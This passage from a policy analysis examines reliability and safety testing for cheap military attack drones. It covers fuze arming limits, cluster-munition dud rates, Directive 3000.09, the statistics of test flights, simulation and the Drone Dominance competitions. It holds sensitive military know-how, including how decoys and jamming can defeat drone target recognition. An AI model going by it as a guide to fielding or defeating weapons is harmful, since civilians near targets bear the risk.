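Engineers can't fire millions of fuzes to check a rate of one in a million, so they rely heavily on analysis. They draw a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back through every combination of failures that could cause it. They usually reach a very low rate by combining independent safeguards, as with the cheap fuel valves. Two locks that each fail once in 1,000 times would fail together once in a million. Where software controls or removes a lock, revision E also requires detailed analysis and testing of that software.

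The Pentagon plans to buy roughly 300,000 drones by 2028 through its Drone Dominance program. If every drone's fuze only just met the 1-in-1,000,000 limit, the expected number that armed or exploded before anyone started the arming sequence would be 0.3. If every fuze only just met the 1-in-1,000 limit, the expected number that armed before reaching a safe distance would be 300, although an armed fuze still needs something to set it off.

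None of these limits depends on the price of the weapon. Crews stand next to a $500 drone just as they do to a $2 million missile, so the drone isn't allowed to arm early any more often. The limits protect the army's own people and equipment, but they don't cover civilians near the target or duds, so every fuze that failed to explode on target in Jajcay's record could have met the standard.

### Duds from cluster munitions

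For most ammunition, a dud is mainly a wasted shot, but cluster munitions showed that duds can endanger civilians when an army fires very large numbers of them. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, which are about as cheap and expendable as a weapon can be. Those that fail to explode on landing can kill whoever picks them up or drives over them, sometimes decades later. In Laos, 9 million to 27 million unexploded submunitions remained after the wars of the 1960s and 1970s and have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties, according to a Red Cross estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024).

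According to the Congressional Research Service, some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2 to 5 percent for cluster submunitions, while specialists who clear old battlefields often reported 10 to 30 percent. Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* (2005) compared the failure rates in a 2004 Pentagon report to Congress with figures from other sources.

| Weapon | Submunitions in US stock | Failure rate in the 2004 report | Failure rate elsewhere |
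|---|---|---|---|
| 155mm artillery shells | About 402 million | 3% | 14% (Army study, 2000) |
| M26 rockets | About 282 million | 5% | 16% to 23% (earlier study) |
| CBU-87 bombs | More than 20 million | 4% to 6% | 7% (UN clearance in Kosovo) |

Even at the Pentagon's rates, firing the whole stock would have left more than 27 million duds. At the higher rates, these three weapons alone would have left over 100 million.

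The Pentagon's figures came from lot acceptance and stockpile tests. *Munitions System Reliability* (2005), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, lists several reasons why weapons fail more often in use than in tests, including age, storage, the angle and speed of release, and the ground they land on. The board was also skeptical of outside estimates, because it thought many used questionable methods, and it found no system for measuring failure rates in combat. The true rates are therefore uncertain, but the Army's own figure of 14 percent makes it hard to dismiss the higher estimates as exaggeration by critics. Helsing's HX-2 drone also did worse at the front than on the test range.

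### The 99 percent rule

Unreliable submunitions were good enough when judged only by their effect on the target. In Iraq in 2003, US troops would fire six rockets with about 4,000 submunitions to destroy one artillery piece in a neighborhood. With a dud rate of 16 percent, about 3,360 exploded, which was enough. The other 640 lay unexploded across an area with a radius of 0.6 miles. Human Rights Watch found that no other coalition weapon caused more civilian casualties in that war.

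Duds also hurt the army that fired them. The Defense Science Board warned that duds could injure US soldiers and block their advance. In 2003 Senator Patrick Leahy suggested to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that removing the duds from Iraq and Afghanistan might cost nearly as much as fixing the submunitions beforehand would have. Leahy was asking the Pentagon to count the harm, which is the second term of the expected-cost formula, as well as the price of the weapon.

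In January 2001, after duds from the Gulf War and Kosovo caused concern, Defense Secretary William Cohen required new submunitions that reached full production from fiscal 2005 onward to work at least 99 percent of the time. The policy allowed waivers and exempted the existing stock of about 728 million submunitions, of which only 30,990 had self-destruct devices in case they failed to explode on landing.

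For fiscal 2005 the Army asked for $42.2 million to fit self-destruct devices to 820,800 submunitions, or about $51 each. At that price, fixing that whole stock would have cost around $37 billion. Better guidance was a cheaper way to reduce duds, because an army that aims more accurately fires fewer rockets. The Pentagon estimated that guided rockets with improved fuzes would leave at least 95 percent fewer hazardous duds per mission than the M26, even though 2.5 percent of their submunitions would still fail.

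A second policy, in June 2008, also covered the old stock. From 2019, it barred US forces, with no waivers, from using cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. Until then, they needed a senior commander's approval to use munitions that exceeded that limit. According to Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure*, Leahy objected that the Pentagon had given itself ten more years to reach a goal it had once set for 2005.

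The 2008 rule also used a slightly different measure, counting the unexploded submunitions left on the ground. A submunition that fails on impact but destroys itself a minute later is not counted, because it leaves nothing for a child to find. This measures the harmful failures directly and lets the army decide how many mission failures to accept.

### How military need overrode the rule

The Pentagon dropped the deadline on November 30, 2017, 13 months before it was due to take effect. According to The Independent, a spokesman said safety technology had not advanced enough to replace the existing stock, and Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan wrote in the new policy that the department "cannot risk mission failure". Shanahan also argued that the arsenal was needed for a possible war with North Korea. The policy lets senior commanders use the older weapons in extreme situations and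 sets no date for retiring them.

Shanahan's memorandum addressed the danger to civilians by arguing that giving up cluster munitions could cause more casualties. US officials had long held that armies without them would fire larger barrages of ordinary shells and rockets. Defenders of cheap drones make the same comparison with artillery, and both arguments are weak because they assume that the older weapon is the only alternative. In 2017, the alternative could have been a more reliable submunition. The Defense Science Board had warned 12 years earlier that no program existed to develop one that was both affordable and highly reliable, and Shanahan's memorandum itself blamed years of budgets that put too little into replacements.

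A looser standard remained for new purchases. New cluster munitions must either meet the 1 percent limit or have advanced safety features, such as a way to disable a submunition within 15 minutes of arming, according to Reuters' *U.S. military to indefinitely delay ban on cluster bombs*.

Military need prevailed again in July 2023, when the United States began sending Ukraine 155mm cluster shells. Since 2009, Congress had banned transfers of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1 percent, but the president can set aside such limits on security grounds. Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells, and its allies could not make them fast enough.

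By 2026 the United States was buying cluster munitions again. It had last budgeted for making new ones in 2007, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for the XM1208, an artillery shell with nine submunitions. At the same dud rate, it would leave an eighth as many duds as the older M864 shell, which holds 72 submunitions. In *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Cluster Munitions Purchase* (2026), Jacobs, Houlahan and three other members of Congress asked the Pentagon for the shell's dud rate and the test conditions behind it. Three days earlier, the admiral in charge of US forces in the Middle East had condemned Iran's cluster munitions as "inherently indiscriminate". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts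 Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) pointed out that this description is at odds with US policy.

The 1 percent rule never applied to drones, which usually carry one warhead each to a chosen target. But enough drones now fly that their duds are worth counting. About 10 percent of Jajcay's sorties ended with an unexploded warhead at the target. If an army launched 300,000 drones with the same results, it would leave about 30,000 unexploded warheads at targets, not counting any live warheads on drones lost to jamming. These duds should be easier to find than submunitions, because a crew with a working video link knows where its drone came down. The Defense Science Board wanted a shared database of the type, number and location of munitions fired, partly to help with clearance, and drone crews could supply much of that data automatically.

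### Where a drone differs from a shell

Lot testing works because the shells left in the lot are practically the same as the ones the inspectors fired. A drone's software, however, can change after the test. The July 2025 memorandum calls for updating software within hours and retraining models each night on data from the day's flights. A drone that passed its lot test in March may therefore recognize trucks differently in April, even if it has only been stored and updated since. The March test would still be good evidence about the motor and the battery.

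Testing more copies also reveals less about a drone's recognition program than it does about shells. Each shell is made separately and could have a bad weld, but flying 50 drones with the same program past the same truck tests one program 50 times. Testers learn more by changing the truck, the light and the background, so autonomous functions require a different test method from lot acceptance.

A shell also does not choose its target, so it hits an ambulance only because a person aimed badly or because wind or a defect carried it off course. Gunners can describe these errors as a distance, such as the radius within which half of the shells land. A drone that chooses its own target can mistake an ambulance for an army truck and fly perfectly to the wrong vehicle two kilometers away. Because the 99 percent rule counts only duds, an army could meet it while its drones attacked the wrong targets.

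The label "munition" is a very poor guide to how autonomous a weapon is. Some munitions have searched for targets for decades. The US Air Force dropped 88 Sensor Fuzed Weapons in Iraq in 2003. Each scatters 40 small warheads that use infrared sensors to look for armored vehicles and are designed to destroy themselves if they find none. The international treaty that bans most cluster munitions exempts some weapons of this kind. But the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's warheads search for only a few seconds, close to a place that an aircrew has chosen, while the Harpy, which is also a munition, can search for hours.

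Munitions reviews do take some account of this. Hall (2017), then an autonomy analyst on the Joint Staff, described the Pentagon's process in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*. Any munition that US services could use in joint operations needs a joint safety review, which covers storage, handling, transport and use. Hall saw the wider process as a way to prevent unintended engagements too, but argued that complex software, hacking and enemy deception add failures that ordinary weapons do not have. He wanted simulation, experiments and rigorous testing to deal with them, and on this view an autonomous drone needs more than the usual munitions review.

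The comparison with munitions is also poor for small drones that return, although they count as consumables too. A scout drone that flies every day for months wears out like an aircraft, and its crew would benefit from knowing how many hours its motors have run. Testing a sample from a lot of new drones reveals little about the condition of one on its hundredth flight.

### How the Pentagon approves drone warheads

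The July 2025 memorandum loosened the aircraft rules for small drones much more than the explosives rules. Requests to arm a drone still go to weapons safety boards, panels of specialists who judge whether troops can safely store, carry and launch a weapon. The boards now have 30 days to respond, but they can meet that deadline by refusing or asking for more data. The memorandum also does not change the permitted rates of early arming.

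In one Marine Corps trial, a temporary clearance was enough to demonstrate a munition but not to adopt it. Marines wanted to drop a live munition called Mjölnir from a SkyRaider drone before the munition had completed its safety certification. Naval Air Systems Command issued a temporary flight clearance after reviewing the drone's configuration, the range control plan and the safety precautions, according to MilitarySpot's *Marines Testing Lethal Drones With Live Ammo*. Major Jessica Del Castillo, who commands a small-drone unit, said in a U.S. Marine Corps account that adopting the munition would still require a full review by the Navy's explosives safety board. The Marine Corps also required units to get a waiver for each live strike exercise with the Neros Archer, an FPV attack drone, until official training guidance was ready, according to its *Guidance for the Fielding of the Neros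 Archer*.

In April 2026, the Drone Dominance program held a competition for warheads that fit drones weighing up to 20 pounds. According to MeriTalk, each entry had to combine a warhead with an electronic or electromechanical safe-and-arm device, which prevents early arming. Officials reviewed entries from 17 vendors and assessed, among other things, how well they worked with various arming devices and with the drones under consideration, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (2026). The five winners were Bravo Ordnance, Kela, Kraken Kinetics, Mountain Horse and Northrop Grumman. Each received $10,000 and a place on a list of preferred munitions that the program presents to drone makers.

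Winning the prize challenge may also shorten a munition's safety review. In Breaking Defense's *Five companies win DoD’s Drone Dominance small drone ‘Lethality Prize Challenge’*, Kevin Landtroop of Bravo said that the company's 2.5-kilogram HitchHiker munition could now get through review in eight weeks instead of months or years. This is one vendor's account, and eight weeks is nearly twice the 30 days that a board has to respond. If munitions spent most of those months waiting in a queue, the Pentagon can save the time without making the review less safe. Cutting the analysis itself could add risk, because a fault tree takes about as long to draw for a cheap warhead as for an expensive one.

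A short list of payloads could improve safety, since reviewers can examine five designs more carefully than dozens. But a payload that is safe by itself may not be safe on every drone, because faulty wiring or a stray signal from the drone could start the arming sequence. In mid-2026 the program was evaluating 79 drones from 49 companies, which would make 395 possible pairs with five payloads.

Manufacturers are also under pressure to cut costs. The Pentagon wants to reduce the average price of a drone from about $5,000 to $2,300, and when it announced the competition, it described the payload as a significant part of the total cost. The safe-and-arm device is an obvious place to save money, since a drone without one would hit its target just as often. The fuze standard prevents manufacturers from making a saving that endangers the crew.

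The Army is trying to spread the cost by developing common parts. Its HEX-ESAD arming device detects which warhead a soldier has fitted and adjusts its safety and firing settings, according to the U.S. Army's *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us*. The device arms in sequence and guides the pilot through the steps with messages in the goggles. A quadcopter needs something like this because it takes off without the violent acceleration that a shell's fuze can use to detect firing.

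If many warheads share one arming device, engineers can analyze it once and thoroughly, but any error in its software will be in every drone that carries it. The memorandum's rapid updates require an automated cybersecurity check, which could find malicious code but would not show whether a fuze might arm too early. The memorandum does not say whether those updates may include the software in an arming device.

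## What testing must show, and how many trials that takes

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires testing before a weapon enters service and again after later changes. It still applies to a drone whose software changes overnight. Step 3 of the case for a lower standard is that a cheap weapon needs less of this testing. The directive contains no exception for cheap weapons, and the number of trials needed supports step 3 only for failures that waste the weapon.

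### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive requires the services to put every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon through "rigorous" verification and validation, followed by realistic engineering and operational tests. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and that it is robust enough to minimize failures and their consequences. Testers must also look for behavior that nobody designed into the weapon. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that the service can quickly reprogram it with new data.

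A plain FPV drone is probably exempt from these duties, because the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. Adding a $100 terminal-guidance module makes it a semi-autonomous weapon, and the testing duties then apply in full, regardless of what the drone costs or how the service buys it.

The directive sets no numerical failure rate. It has one under secretary oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, so its drafters expected somebody to produce numbers. Without them, two honest testers could look at the same 50 flights and disagree about whether they give enough confidence. Each use should have its own number, because an interceptor over the sea and a drone hunting trucks near a town pose very different dangers.

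After a weapon's first operational tests, any change to it must be tested enough to show that critical safety features still work. Testers also have to look for new operating states, roughly the weapon's modes, such as searching, tracking and attacking. If an update adds a mode in which a drone resumes its search after losing a target, testers can learn little about that mode from tests of the older ones, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, can order extra tests of it. If the update changes how the drone moves between modes, the whole weapon may have to repeat its operational testing.

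The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes this as a duty to test again whenever something such as machine learning changes the operating state. The directive's text is a little weaker, because DOT&E, which the Pentagon has since cut, decides how much testing each new state receives. Retraining that changes only which objects the software classifies as trucks may not create a new state. It still requires "appropriate" testing, but the directive does not define how much is appropriate.

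### Senior review and its exceptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the later review, the officials must verify that tests assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action. They also check that the service can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its use or surroundings that could cause failures. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially.

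Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels by attacking incoming equipment rather than people, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. An FPV drone with terminal guidance therefore does not need senior approval, though it still needs testing. An interceptor that finds incoming drones by itself also needs testing, but it probably doesn't need senior approval if it protects a base and an operator can stop it.

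This makes the boundary between the classes important. Just Security's example of a swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives could fall into either class. If hunting the tanks individually counts as autonomous target selection, three senior officials have to examine the test results; otherwise, the service can approve the swarm through its ordinary procedures.

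The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the review and its checklist but not the directive's section on testing. A service with a waiver must therefore still test the weapon, although no senior official has to confirm that it did. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the latest revision for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

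Congress has since tightened its oversight of waivers. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (copy in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy) now requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, describing the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration. The notice is unclassified but may have a classified annex.

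Very little is public about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that required it, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. There is therefore no public evidence of how strictly reviewers would judge a cheap drone.

### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That deadline passed on September 3, and by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a revision. It may have issued one privately, since the law requires the secretary to explain any change to the defense committees within 30 days but not to the public. The 2023 text is the latest public version, and it is unknown what a newer one would change.

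The memorandum's instructions could support either stricter or looser testing. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders rigorous testing to show that it is. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. That is a demanding requirement for a drone trained to recognize trucks from summer photographs. The memorandum makes no exception for cheap weapons and does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

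A separate clause gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standardized test methods for AI in national security to the White House, with publication "where appropriate". The directive now needs a review every year, its first fixed revision cycle according to CSIS. Each review would let the Pentagon add numerical thresholds as evidence accumulates, but would also let it relax the rules.

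Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risks to American troops. His June 12 letter warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). A host country might respond by restricting US bases or flights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. On this argument, even a buyer who cared only about American military power would have to count the risk of harm to others against a launch.

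### What the test manuals add

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The Pentagon has put much of that detail in other documents. The most important for operational testing is the Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

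Much of the manual concerns data. Developers train a network on one set of images, tune it with another, and share a third with testers to measure the finished network. Testers also keep an independent set secret from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the network to recognize those particular images without making it any better at recognizing others. This set must include both familiar examples and unfamiliar ones, such as snow-covered trucks for a network trained on summer images.

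The manual also requires testers to evaluate the network inside the complete weapon, which is especially important for cheap drones. Engineers often compress a network to fit it onto a small processor, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, and the compressed copy can make mistakes that the original did not. Training a network twice on the same data can also produce two networks that behave differently, so a good result for one does not prove that the other works.

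The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labeled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI, because test procedures for these are not mature enough. A drone that had learned its attack maneuvers by trial and error would still have to meet the directive's testing requirements, but without procedures from the manual.

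The Pentagon also publishes non-binding advice, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and, seven months later, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The later guidebook warns that nobody knows how "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot readily interpret, will perform in untested scenarios. It also points out that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. An FPV pilot can turn away from an ambulance even if no test flight included one, but software can do so only if its developers prepared it for ambulances. Testers have to find out whether they did.

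Britain's Ministry of Defence describes testing and evaluation as a disciplined way of collecting and analyzing evidence to understand and improve systems and to provide assurance that they are safe and fit for purpose. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition. Like the American directive, the definition ties the evidence to the weapon's purpose but doesn't set an acceptable failure rate.

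Richard and colleagues distinguish testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system, in which an official weighs the evidence against military need, cost and schedule. A drone's low price can legitimately affect that decision, but it doesn't change how much evaluators can learn about the drone from a given number of flights.

### Counting failure-free trials

Suppose a buyer wants evidence that a drone works at least 99 percent of the time, and testers fly it *n* times without a failure. If its true reliability is *R* and the flights are independent, the chance of such a clean record is *R*^*n*. A less reliable drone would have an even smaller chance. The testers want a drone below the required standard to have little chance of passing, so they choose a confidence level *C* and fly enough trials that

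*R*^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, the right-hand side is 229.1, so the testers need 230 flights. "90 percent confidence" means that a drone below 99 percent reliability would pass no more than one time in ten. A drone that passes does not necessarily have a 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, because that chance also depends on how reliable the maker's drones usually are.

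At high reliabilities and 90 percent confidence, the number of flights required, *n*, is about 2.3 divided by the permitted failure rate. Cutting the permitted rate to a tenth therefore requires about ten times as many flights.

| Reliability to be shown, at 90% confidence | Failure-free trials needed | Cost of weapons at $5,000 each | Cost of weapons at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | $55,000 | $11 million |
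| 90% | 22 | $110,000 | $22 million |
| 99% | 230 | $1.15 million | $230 million |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | $11.5 million | $2.3 billion |
| 99.99% | 23,025 | $115 million | $23 billion |

For mission failures, step 3 is largely right. A buyer who can tolerate wasting one drone in five needs only 11 test flights without a failure, while a buyer who can tolerate wasting only one in 100 needs 230.

But the 11 flights provide very little evidence about harmful failures. Even if none of the 11 drones attacked the wrong object, the test would rule out only rates of mistaken attack above about 19 percent. To show a rate below one in 1,000, testers would need 2,302 flights without a mistaken attack. Each flight would have to give the drone an opportunity to make the mistake, so flights at a lone truck on an empty range would not count.

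By the same calculation, the HX-2's 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster support a hit rate of at least 87 percent at 90 percent confidence, assuming every launch had the same chance of success. That would be a good hit rate for an attack drone, but 17 launches are far too few to show that mistakes are rare.

Live trials alone cannot realistically prove very low failure rates. Showing that mistaken attacks will average no more than one in 10,000 launches would take 23,025 trials without a mistaken attack, more than twice the number of launches. Showing that a fuze meets a limit of one failure in a million would take about 2.3 million trials. Fuze engineers can rely on fault trees instead, but they have no comparable tool for a neural network, which can misread an image even when every part of the drone is working.

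A test that allows no failures can also reject drones that meet the standard. A drone with exactly 99 percent reliability has only a 10 percent chance of completing 230 flights without a failure. One with 99.9 percent reliability would pass 79 percent of the time, so a maker who wanted to be fairly sure of passing would have to do much better than the standard. To reject fewer good drones, testers can allow one failure, but they then need 388 flights for the same confidence. They have to choose the rule beforehand, because adding flights only after seeing a failure gives a bad drone a second chance to pass.

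### What a low price makes affordable

The 230 flights cost $1.15 million with the drones and $230 million with the missiles. Live testing is more affordable for cheaper weapons, which is a reason to require more of it for them.

How many trials are practical also depends on the size of the purchase. Firing 230 Patriot interceptors in tests would have used more than a third of the number Lockheed Martin built in 2025. If the Pentagon buys 300,000 small drones, 230 is less than 0.1 percent of the purchase, and even 2,302 is less than 0.8 percent.

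Every drone lost in a test is one that troops cannot use, as a defender of step 3 could point out, but the tests may make the remaining drones better. If an army buys 10,000 drones and uses 230 for testing, it keeps 9,770. Suppose the drones would hit their targets on 50 percent of launches, and the tests reveal a fault whose repair raises this to 51.2 percent. The 9,770 drones would then score slightly more hits than all 10,000 would have without the repair. A buyer whose drones arrive with as many faults as those of Jajcay's team could expect a much larger improvement.

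Testing involves costs beyond the price of the weapons. Suppose that range time, crews, targets and measuring equipment add $10,000 per flight (an invented figure). The 230 drone flights then cost $3.45 million and the missile firings $232.3 million, so the missile test costs 67 times as much instead of 200 times. For very cheap drones, these added costs could exceed the price of the drones, and cutting that price further would save little.

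Time may limit testing more than money does. At 20 flights a day, 230 flights take 12 days and 2,302 take almost four months. An army fighting a war may reasonably refuse to wait four months for a drone that could save its soldiers now. It could use the drone sooner where few civilians are present and continue testing before allowing it elsewhere. The reason for testing less at first is urgency, which would apply equally to an expensive missile.

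The cost of testing also rises with the number of models. Flying each of the 79 models in the Drone Dominance program 2,302 times would use up about 182,000 drones, or 61 percent of the planned purchase. Testing on this scale makes sense only for the few models the military intends to buy in bulk. An army that buys several models to protect against shared faults must therefore pay for more testing.

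### Conditions the trials leave out

The formula assumes that test flights are a fair sample of the flights the weapon will make in use. If only 23 of 230 failure-free test flights take place in snow, they support a reliability of about 90 percent in snow, even though the whole set supports 99 percent for that mixture of weather. A commander planning a winter campaign would need many more test flights in snow.

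Testing combinations of conditions takes many more trials. If testers distinguish four kinds of light, four of weather, five of background and three levels of jamming, there are 240 combinations. Showing 99 percent reliability in each would take 55,200 drones, which would cost $276 million at $5,000 each. According to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page by the Department of Defense's developmental test office, comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

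Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the Pentagon's manual, can find faults with far fewer flights. Many faults appear when two conditions occur together, such as low sun and a wet road. In the example, testers can cover every pair of conditions with 20 well-chosen flights. But 20 flights are too few to show that the failure rate is low, and they may miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.

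An enemy makes sampling harder by seeking out the conditions in which the drone does worst. Suppose a certain decoy fools a drone 30 percent of the time, but only two of 230 test flights include it. There is a 49 percent chance that the drone ignores the decoy on both flights and the tests don't reveal the weakness. If the enemy then puts the decoy on every road, the drone fails on 30 percent of its flights.

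The Pentagon's guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which specialists try to make the system fail. They might paint a civilian van to resemble a missile launcher, or jam the drone just as it locks on. Each success reveals a weakness for engineers to fix. Failed attempts are weaker evidence about the system's reliability, because the enemy has more time than the testers and can study drones that crash behind its lines.

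### When new software weakens old evidence

If engineers retrain a recognition network every night, as requested in the July 2025 memorandum, and testers take 12 days to complete 230 flights, the version they tested is 12 versions old by the time they finish. The results are then much weaker evidence about the version in service.

Regression testing is the usual response to frequent updates. Engineers keep the cases that earlier versions handled correctly and run every new version on them. A computer can process thousands of stored images overnight without using any drones, and the directive calls for automated tools whenever feasible. Regression tests work well for ordinary software. If an update meant to change only the battery display also alters the steering commands, engineers can see the change by comparing the new results with the old ones.

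For image recognition, testers also have to examine individual mistakes, because retraining can change a network's answer to any image, even one unrelated to the new data. Suppose the old version misclassifies 100 of 10,000 stored images and the new one misclassifies 80. Of those 80 mistakes, 30 may be new, and some of them could be ambulances that the old version recognized. A tester who checked only overall accuracy would miss this. Even a perfect result on this regression test covers only scenes that somebody has already recorded.

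Releasing new versions often also gives a bad drone more chances to pass. A version just below 99 percent reliability completes 230 trials without failure about one time in ten. A maker who tested a new version every night would get a pass after about ten nights on average, even if the drone never improved. To prevent this, testers could require a higher level of statistical confidence for later attempts, or count earlier versions' failures against the new one unless the maker can show what it repaired.

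Reusing the withheld images causes a similar difficulty. A developer learns a little about them from every score, and one who receives a score each night could learn to pass that particular test. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time. This helps if the additions include new scenes from the front, but somebody must collect and label them as quickly as the developers retrain.

Richard and colleagues propose defining in advance when evidence expires. They reviewed 240 testing practices for AI agents that help run military operations, and found that methods designed for stable systems do not justify broad claims about systems that change in use. Their study leaves out simpler machine learning, which includes most drone recognition programs. But a network that changes every night poses a similar problem, and an expiry rule would be a practical way to handle it. An army could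 let test results lapse after a set number of updates, or as soon as the enemy introduces a new kind of camouflage. Until new tests are complete, it could return the drone to missions in which an operator chooses each target.

Another response is to limit how much of the weapon an update can affect. The Pentagon's guidebook includes methods for isolating critical software and for runtime assurance, in which a separate safeguard monitors the system and intervenes if it breaks a limit. For example, a small program that never changes could stop the drone from attacking outside a mapped area, regardless of the recognition network's output. Engineers can test such a rule much more thoroughly than a neural network, because a given position is either inside the area or outside it. The safeguard fails if spoofing gives the drone a false position, and it would not stop the drone from attacking a bus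 inside the area.

### Simulation and flights without warheads

Simulation lets engineers run more trials than any test range could handle. They can send a virtual drone through 100,000 flights with different winds, routes and jammers, including situations too dangerous to stage with people nearby. These flights help test whether the drone turns back when it loses its link, keeps out of a forbidden area, or breaks off when its time runs out.

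Civilian robotics shows both the benefits and the limits of testing. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite navigation does not work and the radio signal may fail. Its engineers used hazard analysis, simulation and laboratory experiments to check that it could retrace its path and land safely. In another project, researchers tested a robotic arm for capturing space debris against 20 requirements, in simulation and on real equipment. Their monitoring software detected faults they had introduced on purpose, but some requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into the limitations of the physical hardware.

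Simulation is least reliable for testing image recognition, because the simulator has to generate the images the network is tested on. A network may depend on details of texture, blur and camera noise that people hardly notice and that a simulator draws incorrectly. It could then recognize every simulated truck but miss real ones, or mistake a real tractor for a tank even though it never confuses the simulated versions. Running more simulations does not remove this error. By the formula, a million runs without a failure would support a failure rate below about 2.3 in a million for simulated trucks, but would not establish that rate for real ones.

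Testers can check part of this by filming real scenes, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the network's outputs on the two. If the outputs agree across many kinds of scene, testers can give simulated results more weight. The check has to use the drone's actual camera, since a cheap lens or sensor may blur the image in ways a better one does not. It also has to include scenes from the front line, where smoke, damage and improvised armor change what vehicles look like.

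Flights without warheads test the real camera and software on real objects. The drone can find a target, lock on, begin its dive and then pull away, so it can fly again the next day. These flights don't test the end of the final approach or the explosion, so testers also need a smaller number of destructive trials.

Testers can collect evidence about mistaken attacks without letting the drone attack. They can mount its camera and computer on an ordinary aircraft, fly over roads with mixed traffic, and record which objects the software would have chosen. These flights consume no weapons, so they cost about the same for a drone as for a missile. A flight past 200 vehicles provides 200 chances to observe a mistake, but not 200 independent trials, because the vehicles share the same light, weather and road, and the network may misread several similar vans for the same reason. Flying over different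 roads in different seasons therefore adds more information than repeating the same route.

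## Competitions and combat use as substitutes for formal testing

Armies that buy cheap drones often don't want to wait for a long test program to find out how well the drones work. The Pentagon holds competitions in which troops fly rival models, and it orders the ones that score best. Germany ordered attack drones after brief trials, and Ukraine tries out new models in combat. Each of these methods can quickly expose a drone that rarely hits its target, but one that occasionally attacks the wrong target is much harder to detect.

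### The Gauntlets

Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's program for buying small attack drones, chooses its suppliers through a series of competitions called Gauntlets. The first took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. About 100 service members flew drones from 25 companies after two hours of training on each model, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes one mission in which they attacked stationary targets up to 10 kilometers away, with no jamming. In another, they had to find a target in an urban setting. Company pilots could earn bonus points by attacking with a live warhead.

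Evaluators measured strike accuracy, setup time and time to find the target, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The final score also included the operators' opinions and an assessment of each company's ability to manufacture in quantity. In Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, Travis Metz, who leads the program, says operators' answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with all the other data.

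The British company Skycutter won with 99.3 points, about 12 more than Neros, a California startup. A company could gain points for its factory or for controls that soldiers liked, so the score was not a hit rate.

The second Gauntlet followed in late summer at Fort Carson, Colorado. S2MARTS, a Pentagon contracting channel, issued the rules to companies in *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026). Harper (2026) reports the results in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

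| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | 25 companies | 23 drone entries from 19 companies |
| Operator training | 2 hours per model | About 3 days (planned) |
| Sorties | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Targets | Stationary | Stationary and moving (under the rules) |
| Jamming | None | Radio and satellite signals (under the rules) |
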